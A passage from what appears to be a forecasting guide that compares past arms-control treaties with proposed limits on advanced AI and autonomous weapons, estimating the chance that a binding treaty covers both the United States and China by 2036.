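The United States has been the most explicit about its objections. It voted for a similar resolution on military AI in 2024, then changed sides. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes its explanation that the later resolution risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology". Klare connects this with President Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI. A government that objects to three days of informal discussion on those grounds would presumably object much more to inspectors in its data centres.

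The nuclear command vote shows why a coder should separate support for an idea from support for a particular text. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, said that humans should keep that control. A year later the three Western powers voted against a resolution with much the same aim. They probably objected to the General Assembly instructing them about their nuclear forces, since they already claimed to follow the rule.

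Two appeals in November 2026 went further than these votes but still asked for little. France and five other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, in The Next Web, reports that signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The Call sets no common limits on risk and no deadlines, and neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. States missed an earlier deadline he set for autonomous weapons talks.

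China's apparently friendlier position may not be a better sign that it will accept binding limits. It has supported UN discussion of AI and offered to host a new organisation, but neither would restrict what Chinese companies build. The closest past case is blinding lasers, on which China had not declared a position before September 1995.

### What a treaty on superintelligence would require

The most detailed proposal comes from researchers, not governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI far better than humans at every mental task) until researchers know how to do so safely. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence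 as likely to cause human extinction.

The main limit applies to training, the process in which chips adjust a model until it performs well. Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations. The proposal sorts runs into three bands:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the coalition must approve and monitor the run.
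- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal.

The limit is strict. By the proposal's estimates, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the legal maximum and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times, and neither was the strongest model of 2025. Companies could keep running existing models but could not train replacements of the same size.

To enforce the limit, the coalition would find the world's AI chips and monitor how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's high-end H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. The coalition would also ban some research, because better algorithms can produce a stronger model from the same amount of computing. It would check compliance with the ban through interviews and whistleblowers,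 which seems much less reliable than counting chips.

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and that governments do not yet have the political will for it. They defend it by arguing that even a 10% chance of extinction far exceeds the risks governments tolerate elsewhere, such as in the nuclear industry. Most of the disagreement about the proposal comes from differing estimates of that chance, since someone who puts it much lower will find the plan's drawbacks harder to justify.

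Leaving such a treaty would also be easier than leaving most arms treaties. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compared the exit terms of treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none set out conditions for ending the whole treaty. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed period of restriction, after which a new organisation would define when development is safe. He also recommends letting members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. He chose four months because that is the fastest a leading data centre has been built so far, and he wanted members to be able to respond if an outsider began to catch up. Finland and the Baltic states left the landmine ban for a similar reason.

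### How the weapons compare

The next table compares the two AI disputes with the five past processes. Several entries are judgements that another coder might make differently.

| Subject | Military value | Owners | Checking compliance | Visible harm before the treaty | Civilian use | Could leaders keep what they had? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | High on land borders | Many | Self-reporting | Very high | None | No |
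| Cluster munitions | High | Many | Self-reporting | High | None | Only some advanced types |
| Blinding lasers | Low | Very few, mostly prototypes | None | Little | Ordinary lasers | Yes, but not use it |
| Chemical weapons | Falling | Few | Inspections | High | Large chemical industry | No |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Five in 1968 | Inspections of non-nuclear states | Very high | Electricity | Yes in 1968, no in 2017 |
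| Autonomous weapons | High and rising | A growing number | Very hard | Some, hard to attribute | Drones and software | Depends on the text |
| Advanced AI | Potentially very high | Two leading countries, several companies | Possible for chips, hard for research | Little of the kind feared | Very large | Existing models, in the main proposal |

Military value makes the major powers less likely to accept binding limits in either AI dispute. They gave up blinding lasers and chemical weapons when they had little use for either. No major power regards autonomous weapons or advanced AI as a burden today. If anything, the war in Ukraine has made drones more valuable to armies, as it has cluster munitions.

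Autonomous weapons are the kind of technology on which Vaynman and Volpe expected few agreements. A drone that a soldier steers and one that picks its own targets can be the same aircraft with different software, so an inspector would have to examine the code, which armies guard closely and can replace within minutes. This is probably the strongest argument against expecting a verified ban. An unverified ban is still possible, since the landmine and cluster munition bans have no inspectors either.

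Advanced AI is easier to check in one respect, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make. Scher and colleagues base their case for verification on this. Control over the chip supply resembles Canada's hold over buyers of nuclear supplies in 1975. An alliance of chip-making countries might have similar influence over states that depend on them, but it would have much less over the United States and China.

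The comparison's weakness is that the computing needed for a given level of AI ability falls every year, while the uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb does not. A limit on training would become looser each year unless members kept lowering it. The proposal deals with this by letting a small executive council, at first only the United States and China, adjust the rules. That is practical, but every other member would have to accept limits that two countries can change. France and India refused the Non-Proliferation Treaty over a milder inequality.

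Inspections raise Coe and Vaynman's problem of how to reveal cheating without revealing secrets. An inspector with continuous access to a data centre might learn a lot about a company's methods or a government's intelligence work. The chemical weapons precedent is somewhat encouraging, since a large private industry accepted inspectors and then lobbied for the treaty. But chemical companies made products other than the banned weapon, while AI companies would be letting in inspectors to stop them from making their main product.

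Visible harm helped the campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and chemical weapons. It is hard to show that an autonomous weapon caused harm, because a witness to a drone strike usually cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target. For advanced AI, the main fear is a catastrophe that has not happened and might leave nobody to negotiate afterwards. Supporters would have to win a ban before the harm occurs, and states have rarely agreed to such bans, never for anything they valued this much.

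Finke replies that belief in the danger can have the same effect. He points out that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted international inspections because they thought nuclear war was an unacceptable risk, and he assumes that governments negotiating over AI would see it similarly. As evidence he cites a statement on extinction risk signed by leading figures in AI from the United States and China. The signatories are mostly scientists and executives, however, and nothing in the 2025 votes suggests that the American or Russian government shares their view. Finke applies his assumption to governments that have already decided to negotiate, and it is reasonable for them, but it cannot help predict whether governments will negotiate.

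### The closest past cases for autonomous weapons

For the United States and Russia, the closest cases are the cluster munition and landmine bans, which neither country ever joined. The same governments blocked binding rules in the same forum, their forces use or are acquiring the weapon, and the majority can move to a stand-alone treaty. Løvold expects that supporters will now have to look outside that forum.

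Human Rights Watch prefers the blinding-laser precedent, but that weapon had few defenders and autonomous weapons have many.

The laser case becomes more relevant if the treaty is narrow. Most supporters want two tiers: a ban on weapons that people cannot control or that target people, and rules for everything else. If the ban covers only weapons that no army wants, as in China's definition, the major powers could give up a future option and keep everything they use, as they did in 1995. Forecasters who agree about every past case could therefore choose different reference classes because they expect different treaties. China and Britain have not refused the idea outright, so they fit the laser case better than the United States and Russia do.

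### The closest past cases for limits on advanced AI

No past case closely matches today's disputes over AI limits. For the United States and China, the two nuclear test bans seem the nearest, because a cap on training, like a test ban, would let them keep their existing systems but make better ones harder to develop. The leading nuclear powers accepted the 1963 ban, while France and China, which were behind, refused it. The United States and China appear to have largely kept to the 1996 ban without ratifying it.

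Who is behind matters as much for AI. Scher and colleagues estimated that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. The gap may now be smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the researcher Sebastian Raschka, put the best downloadable Chinese model about three months behind the best public American ones. A country that is behind has a reason to refuse a freeze, as the Soviet Union did with the Baruch Plan in 1946. A freeze might be easier to accept when countries are nearly equal. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to their first limits on long-range missiles only after the Soviet Union had caught up.

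For other countries, the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better guide. Scher and colleagues expect that nearly all states would follow if the United States and China led, and 96% of the treaty's early opponents eventually joined, which gives that prediction some support. But most of those states had no nuclear weapon or programme to give up, whereas many countries want their own AI industry. The superpowers also kept their arsenals, and they might not have written the treaty if it had bound them as it bound other states.

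Some experts would exclude weapons treaties from the comparison. Finke's survey includes the Paris Agreement on climate change and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, because limits on AI would also mean giving up economic benefits. Forecasters who see advanced AI mainly as an industry could reasonably start with those agreements, while those who see it mainly as a source of military power would start with the nuclear cases. Others would start with the Baruch Plan and other proposals that never became treaties, because no government has formally proposed a draft treaty on AI limits. That seems the best starting point for forecasting the next few years, since the other comparisons all assume that the major powers have already begun to negotiate.

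## Making and checking a forecast for AI limits

The record suggests about a 5% chance that a treaty limiting the development of advanced AI will bind both the United States and China at the end of 2036, and about a 7% chance for a treaty limiting autonomous weapons. Several of the inputs multiplied to get these estimates are guesses, but a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate.

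### Writing a question with a clear answer

"Will the United States and China agree to limit AI?" is a bad question because people could reasonably disagree about whether they already have. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He also described the agreement more narrowly, as covering "major" operations. Neither side has explained how it will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

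A better question is: on 31 December 2036, will a treaty in force oblige both the United States and China not to train or develop AI beyond a stated limit? It still needs some fine print:

- The limit has to be one that a member could break, such as a cap on computing power or a duty to get approval first. A duty to report or consult does not count.
- Both states must have consented to be bound, according to the depositary's records. For a treaty between only the two of them, the exchange of ratification documents counts instead.
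- An American agreement that passes both houses of Congress by simple majorities counts as much as one that two-thirds of the Senate approves. The 1972 agreement that froze American and Soviet missile launchers took that route.
- A treaty that has expired, or that either state has left, does not count. Neither does one whose members have raised the cap so far that it restrains nobody, which Finke treats as the same thing as ending the agreement.

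Some existing questions on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, are good models. *(250M Subsidy) Will 1 or more countries ratify the TAISC AI Treaty* defines ratification as consent to be legally bound and relies on the depositary's records. *What will happen in 2026* excludes non-binding declarations, but it requires at least three signatories. A treaty between the United States and China alone, which is probably the most likely kind, would therefore not count.

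### Four steps for advanced AI

The forecast multiplies four chances, each of which assumes that the step before it has happened.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiators adopt a binding text by the end of 2034 | 5% | 15% | 40% |
| The United States joins, given a text | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| China joins, given that the United States does | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| The treaty still binds both at the end of 2036 | 65% | 85% | 95% |
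| **All four** | **0.2%** | **2.6%** | **18%** |

No government has formally proposed a draft, so the chance of a text is the chance of an official proposal times the chance that the proposal produces a text. Among the nine treaties for which Bennett gives both dates, the median wait between the first suggestion and the first official proposal was about eight years. Researchers began publishing proposals to limit AI development around 2023, so a similar wait would put an official proposal in about 2031. A 50% chance of a proposal by then is probably generous, because Bennett studied only successes. The working figure for a serious proposal producing a text within ten years was 40%. That should drop to about 30% here, because less than ten years would remain and a cap on training would need inspections. Multiplying 50% by 30% gives an estimate of 15%. The low estimate is 30% times 15%, or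 4.5%, and the high estimate is 80% times 50%, or 40%.

The estimate for the American step starts from the 31% chance that a major power drops its resistance if talks succeed. The United States signed four of the eight treaties and ratified only three of those, so 25% seems fairer. Its current position would justify a lower figure. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). But his term ends in January 2029, probably before any text is ready. The high value fits a treaty that the United States itself proposed.

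The United States has joined four of the eight treaties. China was a party to two of those, on chemical weapons and blinding lasers, within ten years of the American date. It refused the other two in the 1960s, when it was far behind the superpowers. China is now close behind in AI, and the United States is unlikely to ratify a cap that China has rejected. Half is therefore too low an estimate of the chance that China joins if the United States does, and the middle value used here is 80%.

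The last step accounts for the chance that countries leave the treaty. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years before the United States left it in 2002, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles lasted 31 before the United States left in 2019, and New START lasted 15. That is three endings in 76 combined years, or about 4% a year. An AI treaty would be two or three years old at the end of 2036, so at that rate it would have about a 90% chance of surviving. It would probably be easier to leave than those treaties, though, so 85% seems reasonable. The four months' notice that Finke recommends is shorter than the notice period in roughly seven out of ten of the 86 agreements he compares it with. He also assumes that members could not switch off one another's data centres, which leaves reputation as the main reason for a great power to comply.

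The next table changes one step at a time and keeps the other three at their middle values.

| Step changed | Result at its low value | Result at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.9% | 6.8% |
| United States | 1.0% | 5.1% |
| China | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| Survival | 2.0% | 2.9% |

The forecast depends most on the chance that governments produce a treaty text, and next on whether the United States joins. Someone with a few hours to improve it should spend most of them finding out whether any government is about to propose a draft, and very little time on China's ratification procedure.

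### Why the American and Chinese decisions go together

If a forecaster gave China the same 25% chance as the United States and treated the two decisions as independent, the chance that both join a finished treaty would be about 6%. Multiplying 25% by the 80% figure instead gives 20%, more than three times as high.

The decisions are linked partly because each government fears limiting itself while the other continues without limits. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a treaty the classic solution to this problem, since each side's promise gives the other a reason to make its own. The United States would probably insist that both promises be in writing. It let New START lapse partly because China was outside it, and in 1997 some senators wanted to delay joining the Chemical Weapons Convention until Russia had joined.

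The US and Chinese governments would also react to the same events and the same treaty text. An accident that frightened Washington would probably frighten Beijing, and terms loose enough for American companies would probably suit Chinese ones.

The same link can also keep both countries out of a treaty. The United States and China signed the 1996 test ban on the same day and neither has ratified it, with China apparently waiting for the United States. Across the eight treaties, these are the only two signatures by major powers that never led to ratification. There are signs of a similar stalemate over AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes Xi calling in Shenzhen for AI to stay under human control while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Three days before they met, the US Commerce Department further restricted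 China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead.

The essay proposes a conditional treaty that would limit development only once serious threats appeared. Governments would give up little by joining at first, so the values for both the American and Chinese steps might need to be higher. The treaty's trigger would determine whether it met the terms of the question. If members could dispute whether the threat had arrived, the treaty would be closer to a promise to consult than to a binding limit.

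### Allowing for AI's speed and for shocks

The joining rates come from treaties on weapons that changed slowly. A landmine in 2020 worked much like one in 1997, so a government could take fifteen years to decide and still face roughly the same choice. Opinion about AI changes much faster. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares two surveys that asked researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task. The median date for a 50% chance moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

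The speed of AI development could make a treaty less likely. If negotiators agreed on a cap in 2031, it might be obsolete before legislatures voted on it, and a state that waits to join may have more to give up each year.

One reason for optimism is that a shock could shorten the delay from decades to months, as has happened before. The 1963 test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis by ten months. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention 24 days after the sarin attack near Damascus. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted two treaties by that September. The Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* also notes that states with very different world views have reached agreements before, and describes a possible quiet convergence on extreme risks.

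These examples are better evidence that shocks produce treaties quickly than that they produce strict ones. The Chernobyl treaties oblige states to report nuclear accidents and to help one another afterwards, but they did not close any reactors. The 1963 ban still allowed underground testing. Shocks can also make governments less willing to accept limits, as when India's nuclear test at first made ratification harder in Italy and Japan. If the shock were an AI-enabled attack, some governments would conclude that they needed better AI.

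One way to include this is to make two forecasts, one with an AI disaster and one without, and weight them by probability. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a disaster before the mid-2030s that both governments take seriously. After such a disaster, the probabilities of the four steps might be 45%, 50%, 85% and 85%, which multiply to 16%. Without one, the forecast stays at 2.6%. The weighted average is 0.25 × 16% + 0.75 × 2.6%, or 6%. Some of the past treaties followed shocks, so this partly double-counts the effect, and 5% seems a fair final figure. A forecaster who gives such a disaster a 50% chance would get about 9% before adjusting for double counting.

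### A protocol on autonomous weapons

Forecasters can ask the same question about autonomous weapons, with the same date: will a binding treaty that bans or restricts them cover both the United States and China at the end of 2036? The negotiating forum matters so much here that each route needs its own column.

| Step | CCW protocol | Stand-alone treaty |
|---|---|---|
| States adopt a binding text in time | 15% | 40% |
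| The United States joins, given a text | 50% | 3% |
| China joins, given that the United States does | 85% | 50% |
| The treaty still binds both | 95% | 95% |
| **All four** | **6%** | **0.6%** |

Of the nine proposals that consensus bodies blocked, none later became a treaty in the same body and four became treaties elsewhere. Zero in nine is still compatible with a chance of up to about 28%, and the expert group has until 2028 to draft something, so 15% is a defensible forecast for a treaty within the consensus body. It may be too high if Russia still refuses any negotiation. The 40% forecast for a stand-alone treaty is slightly below the four in nine that became treaties elsewhere.

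The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopts texts by consensus, so the United States would have to accept a new protocol before it could be adopted, and would then need to ratify it. US ratification took about three years for the amended landmine protocol and thirteen for the protocol on blinding lasers, so the estimated chance of ratification in time is 50%. For a stand-alone treaty, the starting rate is a 3–6% chance per decade that a major power joins if it would have to give up a weapon in service. Less than a decade would remain, so the starting chance would be lower than that.

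Adding the columns gives about 7%. There is about a 50% chance that some treaty on autonomous weapons will exist by then, but in most of those cases it would bind neither the United States nor China. Headlines about "a global ban" will tend to make these two forecasts hard to tell apart.

Official deadlines are poor evidence of when states will reach an agreement. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026) describes Guterres's 2026 target for a binding agreement, which states have missed. Liu (2025) had warned in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that they might miss it.

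### How public forecasts compare

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, has a question titled *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* on whether the United States and China will both sign such a treaty. In August 2025, forecasts on another Metaculus question, whether both countries would be party to an AI treaty, were about 17% for 2030, 26% for 2035 and 36% for 2040.

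Manifold's markets have looser criteria or much less trading. *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* covers a halt to training or deployment above some threshold, with serious enforcement, and a "coordinated policy" would count in place of a treaty. *Which AI Hardware Governance Scenarios Will Come True?* includes a treaty, possibly non-binding, that relies on controls built into AI chips. *AI Singularity (props)* includes an agreement between at least the United States and China to restrict frontier research.

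| Question | Forecasters | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: both sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI | 19 | 35% by 2030, 59% by 2035, 71% by 2040 (January 2025) |
| Manifold: moratorium on frontier AI | 9 | 23% by the end of 2033 |
| Manifold: treaty using chip controls | 3 | 34% by 2030 |
| Manifold: agreement restricting frontier research | 10 | 6% before 2027 (March 2026) |

Most of these forecasts are far above 5%, partly because of wording. If a signature is enough and a treaty that only monitors AI counts, the probabilities might be 40% for a text, 50% for an American signature and 95% for a Chinese one, which multiply to 19%. That is close to the 26% for 2035 from August 2025, but far below the 59%. The rest of the gap is real disagreement. The 59% came from 19 people in January 2025, before the United States refused the Paris summit declaration or voted against the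 UN resolutions on military AI.

Small groups' answers to loosely worded questions are weak evidence, but they deserve some weight. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also warns that expert surveys on AI give substantially different answers when the questions are framed differently. A forecaster who started at 5% and gave the 26% figure a tenth of the weight would move to about 7%, a change well within the method's error.

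On autonomous weapons, the crowd's forecast is closer to the record. Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021) put the chance of an American signature before 2031 at 5% in October 2025, with 48 forecasters, down from 11% in December 2024, with 46. The steps above imply about an 8% chance that the United States is bound by the end of 2036, six years after the Metaculus deadline. The question's wording could still cause trouble, since states join a CCW protocol by notifying their consent rather than by signing.

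### Events that should move the forecast

The figures below apply to the 5% forecast for advanced AI. They come from changing the relevant steps and rounding.

| Event | New forecast |
|---|---|
| Another joint statement or dialogue without legal force | 5–6% |
| An American president takes office in 2029 after campaigning for a treaty | 8% |
| The United States or China formally proposes a binding limit | 10% |
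| Both governments publicly blame a disaster on AI | 15% |
| Both open talks with a mandate for a binding text | 15–20% |
| Both sign a binding text | 55% |
| Other states open a treaty without either of them | No change |
| No government has proposed a draft by the end of 2030 | 2% |
| American and Chinese forces fight each other | 2% |

The first row covers most of what has happened so far. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a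 sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks was possible. That fits the evidence, and a narrow deal would matter mainly if it had legal force and gave the two sides practice at checking each other.

Even after a joint signing ceremony, the forecast should not be much above one in two, because the United States ratifies about three in four of the arms treaties it signs, China might still wait, and the treaty would have to last.

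### Checking the forecast and avoiding common errors

Nobody can score a 2036 forecast until 2036, so it helps to add questions that resolve sooner. On the reasoning above, there is about a 25% chance that a government will formally propose a binding limit on AI development by the end of 2028, and about a 45% chance that willing states will have begun negotiating a stand-alone treaty on autonomous weapons by then. The Institute for Security and Technology took a similar approach in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), working with Metaculus to have experienced forecasters judge which confidence-building measures between the United States and China might succeed.

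The usual way to score such answers is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. If the event given a 25% chance doesn't happen, the score is 0.0625, and if it does, the score is 0.5625. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. One score is little evidence, but ten or twenty would show whether the method is too pessimistic.

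Most mistakes in this kind of forecast are easy to make and change the answer by a predictable amount. For example, counting signatures as joining would raise the middle estimate from 2.6% to about 4.5%, assuming a one-in-three chance that the United States signs and a nine-in-ten chance that China then follows.

Ignoring exits raises the middle estimate here only from 2.6% to 3%. It would matter more in a forecast for 2050, because a treaty with a 4% chance of ending each year has about a one-in-three chance of ending within ten years.

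Choosing the reference class to suit the answer does more damage, because it is hard to notice in oneself. If the American step used the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 39% chance of joining within ten years, the middle estimate would be 4%. If it used the 5% chance from cases where a major power had to give up a weapon in service, the middle estimate would be 0.5%. Both choices sound reasonable when described briefly. Forecasters can guard against this simply by writing down their reference class before calculating anything, then publishing the result from at least one rival class beside their own.

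The last error is to read a low rate as "never". The United States helped adopt a ban on blinding lasers in 1995, but in January of that year a 5% forecast of this would have looked too high. A forecaster who gives 5% to twenty such events should expect about one of them to happen. A one-in-twenty chance of a binding cap on AI training may be worth some preparation by a government or company, just as people insure houses that will probably not burn down.
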